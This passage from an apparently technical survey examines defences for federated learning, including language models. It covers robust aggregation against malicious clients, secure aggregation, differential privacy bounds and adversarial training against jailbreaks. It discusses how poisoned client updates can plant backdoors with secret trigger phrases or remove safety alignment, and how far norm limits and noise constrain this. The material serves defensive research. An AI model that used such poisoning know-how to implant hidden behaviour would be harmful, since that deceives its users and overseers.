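| Model | Without FedEAT | With FedEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.259 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.150 | 0.166 |

FedEAT helped one model somewhat, made almost no difference to another and made the third slightly worse. The paper also reports attack success rates of zero for a Gemma model, but this model was useless because it answered "yes" to everything. The attacks failed because that answer contains no harmful instructions.

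These results don't show how well the system withstands Byzantine attacks, because no client was malicious in any of the reported tests. The geometric median combined only honest updates, although the paper's introduction presents malicious clients as one of the problems to solve.

The paper's mathematics also contains an inconsistency. In the notation used here, with $z$ for the embedding vectors, the printed objective is

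$$\min_w \Big( L(f_w(z),\,y) - \lambda \max_{\|d\|\le e} L(f_w(z+d),\,y) \Big).$$

The minus sign in the formula reverses the purpose of adversarial training, because a model can minimise the expression by having a very high loss on perturbed prompts. Training a robust model would require a plus sign. In the printed algorithm, each client instead computes the loss on the perturbed prompt and changes its parameters to lower it. But the algorithm leaves out the loss on unchanged prompts, which the formula includes to preserve ordinary performance. The algorithm is therefore a better guide than the formula for reproducing FedEAT, but anyone using it would still have to decide how to balance perturbed and ordinary prompts.

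### Tests with both attackers

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the same federated language model against both perturbed inputs and clients that send false updates. The closest recent work tests either both attacks on images or only one attack on a model that processes text.

Lorica, the system by Qi and colleagues, is the most complete attempt on images. It extends Sylva, which the same group presented at a security conference in 2025. Each client does adversarial training and uploads only its LoRA matrices, while its classifier, the part that turns the model's internal features into a label, stays on its own machine. The server puts clients with similar updates into groups. Within each group, it takes the coordinate-wise median as the centre and measures each client's distance to it. It excludes client $i$ from the average if its distance $\psi_i$ is too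 large:

$$\psi_i > \operatorname{median}(\psi) + c \cdot \operatorname{MAD},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical difference between a distance and the median distance, and $c$ sets how strict the filter is. If five clients have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0, the median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.1. With $c = 3$ the limit is 1.5, so the server excludes only the last client. Grouping reduces the conflict between the two defences, because the server compares an honest client with unusual data to others like it instead of to everyone.

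After the last round, each client fine-tunes a few layers on its own unchanged images to regain ordinary accuracy. Malicious clients can't interfere with this step. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 15 honest clients, Lorica reached 60.8% ordinary and 57.5% adversarial accuracy, compared with 39.3% and 42.5% for standard adversarial training with plain averaging.

Qi and colleagues then made one or two of the 15 clients (5% to 15%) malicious, having them swap labels or send false updates. Lorica kept higher accuracy of both kinds than Sylva combined with the median or the trimmed mean, and its lead grew with the share of attackers. This is evidence that one system can resist both attacks to some degree, at least for image classifiers and a small share of malicious clients. The malicious clients used existing methods that were not designed to evade Lorica's filter, so an adaptive attacker might do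 better.

An earlier study, *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?* (2022), also considers both attackers who interfere with training and attackers who perturb inputs. It combines adversarial training with differential privacy rather than with a robust aggregation rule.

*Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues) studies Llama-based models that classify documents in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An attacker can change both the links and the words. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, this attack reduced one model's accuracy from 86.2% to 48.6%, and the paper's defence, STRUM, restored it to 84.5%. In STRUM, each of the five clients trains on perturbed links and texts and then measures how much its predictions change under attack. The server gives more weight to clients whose predictions change less.

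The malicious clients in Shi and colleagues' tests only construct perturbed inputs and don't send false updates. STRUM's weighting would offer little protection against false updates, since each client calculates its own robustness score. If four honest clients have scores of 0.8 and a malicious one claims a perfect score of 1, its weight rises only from 20% to 24%. But the rule doesn't limit the size of its update, so the update could still dominate the average.

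A proper test on a language model should measure ordinary performance and resistance to jailbreaks, each with and without malicious clients. The malicious clients should also try to weaken the adversarial training specifically, as in the experiments by Zizzo and colleagues, because attacks on general performance might not reveal whether the adversarial training can be undermined.

For chatbots, the server might avoid much of the conflict by doing the adversarial training itself after the last round. Ye and colleagues' server-side repair already fine-tunes the combined model on harmful requests and refusals, and the server could also perturb the embeddings of those requests, as Xhonneux and colleagues did. The server can do this because harmful requests, unlike medical records or private messages, don't have to come from the clients. The clients would avoid the extra computation, their updates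 would not differ more from one another, and malicious clients could not tamper with the adversarial training. A classifier for hospital letters would be harder to protect this way, because the server would need letters similar to the ones the hospitals can't share.

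## How privacy protection helps or hinders each defence

Secure aggregation masks each client's update, and the masks cancel in the sum whatever the updates contain. The server therefore learns only the sum, but most robust aggregation rules need the individual updates. If ten updates sum to −10, all ten clients may have sent −1, or nine honest clients may have sent updates that sum to 9 while an attacker sent −19. The server cannot distinguish the two cases. TU Berlin's *The Byzantine Threat Model*, a textbook chapter, gives a larger example in which one client among 100 uploads −100 times the average honest gradient, reversing the sign of the sum.

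Encryption causes the same problem. In *FedShield-LLM* (2025), clients encrypt their LoRA updates so that the server can combine them without reading them, but this also means the server cannot filter them. The strongest defences for language models, such as the probe by Tao and colleagues and the hypergraph method by Li and colleagues, need to examine each client's LoRA update. Li and colleagues describe clients as sharing their updates through secure aggregation, but this would give the server only the sum of the updates, and their defence could not work from that.

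### Proving that a hidden update is small

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can convince the server that its hidden update meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce norm-bounding. Each client commits to an update that it can't change later and proves that the update's length is within the limit. If the limit is 1.2, a client that sends −19 cannot produce a valid proof.

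In tests on image classifiers with 30 or 40 clients per round and without a limit on update length, a single malicious client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A limit prevented this, even against three attacks designed to work within it. A suitable limit also stopped a client that attacked in every round, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell.

Those backdoors affected common inputs, for example by making the model read sevens as ones. Honest clients hold many sevens, so their updates counteract the attack. Norm limits did much less against backdoors on rare inputs, such as European-style sevens, which few honest clients have. A secret trigger phrase is also very rare in honest clients' text, so norm limits probably protect a language model better against attempts to ruin its overall performance than against backdoors.

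### Averaging in groups

The server can also divide the clients into groups and use secure aggregation within each one. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021), the server learns only the group averages and applies a rule such as the median to them. Larger groups hide each client better, but an attacker then spoils the updates of more honest clients. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, random grouping gives these averages:

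| Clients per group | Groups with at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |

With groups of ten, most of the averages contain a false update, so the median has no honest majority to rely on.

The method repeats the process with new random groups, which gives honest clients another chance to be in a group without attackers. But repetition can reveal individual updates. Suppose four clients hold the updates $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the server pairs them in all three possible ways while the updates stay the same. It gets $a+b$, $a+c$ and $a+d$, which add up to $2a$ plus the total of all four updates. The server also has the total, so it can calculate $a$.

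*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses overlapping groups to find the attackers, much as a laboratory tests pooled blood samples. If two suspicious groups share one member, that member is the most likely attacker. The server then removes the suspected clients and trains with the rest. *FLCert* (2022) instead trains a separate model for each group, so a malicious client can affect only the models of its own groups.

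### Splitting the computation

Two servers can run a robust rule together although neither sees an update. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, describe the steps:

1. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. For example, it could split 1.0 into 7.3 and −6.3.
2. The servers jointly compute the distance between every pair of updates. Only the second server learns these distances.
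3. The second server applies Krum or another distance-based rule to decide how much weight each client gets.
4. The servers jointly compute the weighted sum, which only the first server learns.

The result is the same as under the unprotected rule, and clients upload at most twice as much. Privacy holds only if the two servers do not combine their shares. The second server also learns which clients have similar updates.

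Tao and colleagues' probe would work with this arrangement because its score depends on a weighted sum of the update's entries, and each server can compute that sum on its own share. Scaling the update to length 1 requires its length, which the servers can compute in the same way as a distance.

A single server is enough if the clients hold shares of each other's updates. In *ByzSecAgg* (2023), the server learns the distances between updates, selects clients with Multi-Krum, and recovers only the sum of the selected updates. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, add nearest neighbour mixing, which helps when clients' data differ. They trained a digit classifier on very uneven data with 40 clients, 10 of them malicious. Under the attack from *Fall of Empires*, mixing raised Krum's best accuracy from 23.5% to 52.2%. However,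 in their scheme each client's communication grows with the square of the number of clients, whereas in *ByzSecAgg* it grows roughly in proportion to that number.

Egger and Bitar also tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on classifying the sentiment of short texts. Three of the 15 clients used Baruch and colleagues' attack. To reduce communication, each client sent five numbers per round instead of a gradient of 355 million. All clients shifted the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the same five random directions, and each client reported how much its loss changed along each one. Models trained with private Krum and Multi-Krum were about as accurate as those trained with a trimmed mean without privacy.

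This is good evidence that a server can filter hidden updates from a language model with an acceptable amount of communication, though training took 20,000 rounds. The test covered one attack on a classifier and did not include backdoors or attempts to remove safety alignment. The method hides only the updates, so the finished model may still reveal training data. Preventing that requires differential privacy.

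### How clipping and noise limit an attacker

Differential privacy begins by limiting the length of each update, as RoFL does. If every update has length at most $C$ and the server averages $n$ of them, $f$ malicious clients can contribute at most $fC/n$ to the average in each round. One phone among 6,500 can contribute at most $C/6{,}500$, and one hospital among ten at most $C/10$. A hospital that pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds can contribute up to $10C$ in total, although honest updates may counteract it.

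The limit holds only if the attacker can't avoid the clipping. With secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own updates, so the server needs proofs that they did.

Adding noise can limit what attackers do to the finished model. Under pure client-level privacy, where $\delta = 0$, one client can multiply the probability of any outcome, such as the model containing a certain backdoor, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $f$ clients by at most $e^{f\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, these limits are about 2.7 for one client and about 20 for three. If the backdoor would appear by accident in one training run in a million, three attackers could raise its chance to at most about 20 in a million.

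The bound weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows. With 14 attackers and $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 1.2 million, so the bound allows the backdoor to appear every time. With $\varepsilon = 10$, which Xu calls reasonable for privacy, the factor is 22,000 for one attacker and 485 million for two. If 250 phones each supplied one of the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the bound would be useless even at $\varepsilon = 1$. A positive $\delta$ weakens it further.

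Many experiments protect single training examples instead of whole clients. A client with 500 poisoned examples then counts as 500 attackers in the bound, and the bound doesn't cover a client that forges its update.

### Noise before or after filtering

Clients that don't trust the server have to add noise before they upload. Suppose each update has 3.41 million LoRA parameters and a length of at most $C$, and the client adds noise with standard deviation $C$ to each parameter. The noise vector then has a length of about $\sqrt{3{,}410{,}000}\,C$, which is about 1,850 times the maximum length of the update.

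This noise hides the differences between updates that a robust rule relies on. The squared distance between two honest updates is now about 6.8 million $C^2$, with a standard deviation of about 5,200 $C^2$ across pairs. If an attacker shifted its update by $72C$, far more than any honest client's contribution, the squared distance would rise by only one standard deviation.

A trusted server can instead filter the original updates and add noise once, to the sum. The table shows how much noise remains in the average if the server keeps all the updates. Both methods give each client's contribution the same protection, but only noise added by the clients also protects it from the server.

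| Clients per round | Noise added by each client | Noise added once by the server |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 584 $C$ | 185 $C$ |
| 6,500 | 23 $C$ | 0.28 $C$ |

The average of the honest updates has a length of at most $C$, so in a single round only the server's noise with 6,500 clients is smaller than the signal. Training can still progress with more noise, because the noise partly cancels over many rounds.

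Filtering updates before adding noise complicates the privacy calculation. If one client changes its data, a plain average changes by at most $2C/n$. Krum might select a different client's update, which can change the result by up to $2C$, so the server would need $n$ times as much noise for the same guarantee. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes this conflict and has each client add noise before the server takes a trimmed mean. The trimming then can't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it has to work on noisy values.

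LoRA adds a further difficulty. If clients add noise $N_B$ and $N_A$ to their two matrices, the model uses

$$(B+N_B)(A+N_A) = BA + N_BA + BN_A + N_BN_A .$$

The last term multiplies noise by noise. Fixing $A$ leaves only $BA + N_BA$, so it helps privacy as well as security. But *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) points out that a fixed matrix limits what the model can learn, and proposes a way to update both matrices. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proposes alternating between them, and tests this on image models and RoBERTa. Both papers aim to preserve accuracy despite the noise, not to resist malicious clients.

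### What theory says about the combined cost

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, were the first to study the combination theoretically. They assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn clients' data, that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, and that each client adds its own noise. Krum, the median and similar rules are known to work if the spread of the honest updates is small enough compared with the true gradient $\nabla L$:

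$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d s^2}}{\|\nabla L\|} \le k, \qquad s = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the honest gradients without noise, $d$ the number of parameters, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise, $b$ the batch size, and $k$ a constant that depends on the rule and the number of attackers. The privacy parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ apply to a single round.

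The total noise grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with batch size, because each example in a larger batch has less influence on the gradient. For Krum and the median, the condition can hold only if the batch size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{nd}$, which is about 5,800 with ten clients and 3.41 million LoRA parameters. The theory gives no exact constant, but for comparison, each client in Ye and colleagues' main experiment had only 500 examples. Training all 7 billion parameters would make $\sqrt{nd}$ 45 times larger.

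The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it doesn't prove that an attack will succeed. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore ran experiments on a phishing-detection model with only 69 parameters. Five of the 11 clients were malicious, and the server averaged the six updates that lay closest together. With batches of 50 examples, training withstood the noise or the attacks alone, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, it withstood both together.

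Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, reached a less pessimistic result. They also assume a curious server, but allow clients' data to differ, and $\varepsilon$ covers the whole training. If each client has $m$ examples and the guarantee protects single examples, the unavoidable error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right),$$

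ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, and the last is the cost of robustness alone when honest clients differ by $G$. The middle term is the extra cost of having both. It is smaller than the first term by a factor of $d/f$, so in a large model the extra cost is small compared with the cost of privacy itself.

The proof that this error is unavoidable uses a simple squared loss. Its first term requires a very small $\varepsilon$, below about 0.02 for ten clients with 500 examples each. The matching method is proven for smooth losses that are strongly convex or have a similar shape. The losses of language models generally don't have such a shape.

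It also needs a special rule that averages the set of $n-f$ updates whose largest spread in any direction is smallest. Finding this set means checking every possible selection, which is feasible for ten clients with three attackers (120 selections) but not for 100 clients with ten attackers (17 trillion). If the median is used instead, the proven upper limit on the middle term is $d$ times larger.

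*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents a faster aggregation rule and a way to use less noise without trusting the server. Each pair of clients agrees on secret random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. This noise hides each update but largely cancels in the average. The table compares the error due to privacy for strongly convex losses when the privacy guarantee protects whole clients.

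| Who adds the noise | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Each client independently | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Pairs of clients, with $f$ attackers | $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| A trusted server | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

The first and last rows show training without attackers. With five malicious clients among 100, the method reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, the same as a trusted server without attackers. When clients added noise independently, accuracy was about 30% at best. All honest clients had similar data, and $\varepsilon$ was between 26 and 40. At $\varepsilon = 26$, the privacy guarantee limits one client's influence only to a factor of about 200 billion, so any protection against attackers came from the filter.

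The conflict between privacy and robustness therefore depends largely on whether the clients trust the server. Allouah and colleagues' 2023 paper cites results that the two help each other when the server is trusted, because both require that no small group of inputs can decide the outcome. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) addresses a different limitation, the strong assumptions behind most of these proofs.

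Guerraoui and Gupta (2024) wrote in *Robust and Private Federated Learning on LLMs* that it "remains to be seen" whether client noise and robust averaging work together for large language models. The later experiments with RoBERTa cover hidden updates with malicious clients and differential privacy without them, but not differential privacy with malicious clients.

### Privacy and perturbed inputs

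The server can't see client text, so it can't use that text to build adversarial examples or to test the model on them. Clients can do both, and building the examples doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if clients clip their updates and add noise as usual. But clipping can distort adversarial training. In the earlier example with two clients, the perturbations changed the gradients to 2.25 and −0.75, which average 0.75. Clipping to length 1 shortens only the larger gradient, so the average drops to 0.125.

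Differential privacy can also protect directly against perturbed inputs, but only if the noise is in the right place. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019), Lecuyer and colleagues add noise when the model makes a prediction. The protected "data" is then the input, and two inputs count as neighbours if the attacker could change one into the other. With $\delta = 0$, such a change can lower the expected probability of the top class by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and raise that of another class by at most the same factor. The prediction is therefore safe if

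$$p_{\text{top}} > e^{2\varepsilon}\, p_{\text{second}} .$$

If the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, their ratio is 3.5. That is enough for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which requires 2.7, but not for $\varepsilon = 1$, which requires 7.4.

Private training limits the effect of changes to the training data, so it does not certify a model's predictions against changes to the input. For example, a training procedure that always returns the earlier linear model with 1,000 weights, whatever its training data, is perfectly private ($\varepsilon = 0$), but tiny changes to the input can still flip that model's decisions.

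Experiments on image classifiers have given conflicting results on whether private training helps or harms robustness. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) found privately trained models less robust than ordinary ones. Some settings also made gradients less useful to an attacker, so the models looked safer in tests than they were. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Zhang and Bu, 2022) found that private models could be more robust than ordinary ones, given well-chosen settings and pre-training on public data. Federated language models usually start from a pre-trained model too, but these results don't cover jailbreaks or other attacks on text.

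### Defences that need only the combined model

Some defences never require the server to see an individual update:

| Defence | What the server needs | Compatible with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| Krum and other distance-based rules | Distances between updates | With secret sharing or groups |
| Median, trimmed mean | Every update | With groups |
| Probe, hypergraph method | Every update | Not as published |
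| Norm-bounding | The length of each update | With proofs |
| Testing each client's model on trusted data | Every update | No |
| Adversarial training on the clients | The sum of the updates | Yes |
| Testing or certifying the combined model | The combined model | Yes |
| Safety or adversarial training by the server | The final model | Yes |

Another advantage of the last two is that they preserve any differential privacy guarantee from training. Such a guarantee still holds after any further work on the model that doesn't use the clients' data, and Ye and colleagues' server-side repair uses none of it, with or without embedding perturbations.

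Tests of the combined model can show that something is wrong but not which client caused it. The server can reject the whole round, as in Zizzo and colleagues' certified method, but this also discards the honest updates. Attackers could exploit this by sending obviously harmful updates. With 6,500 phones per round, attackers controlling 0.01% of all phones could force a rejection in about half the rounds. Norm-bounding would make this attack harder.

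Google's newer keyboard system trains models inside sealed processors. A program inside them could in principle examine each phone's text, discard poisoned examples and only then add noise. It would act as the trusted server that is preferable in theory, provided that the processors stay sealed and the privacy calculation accounts for the filtering.
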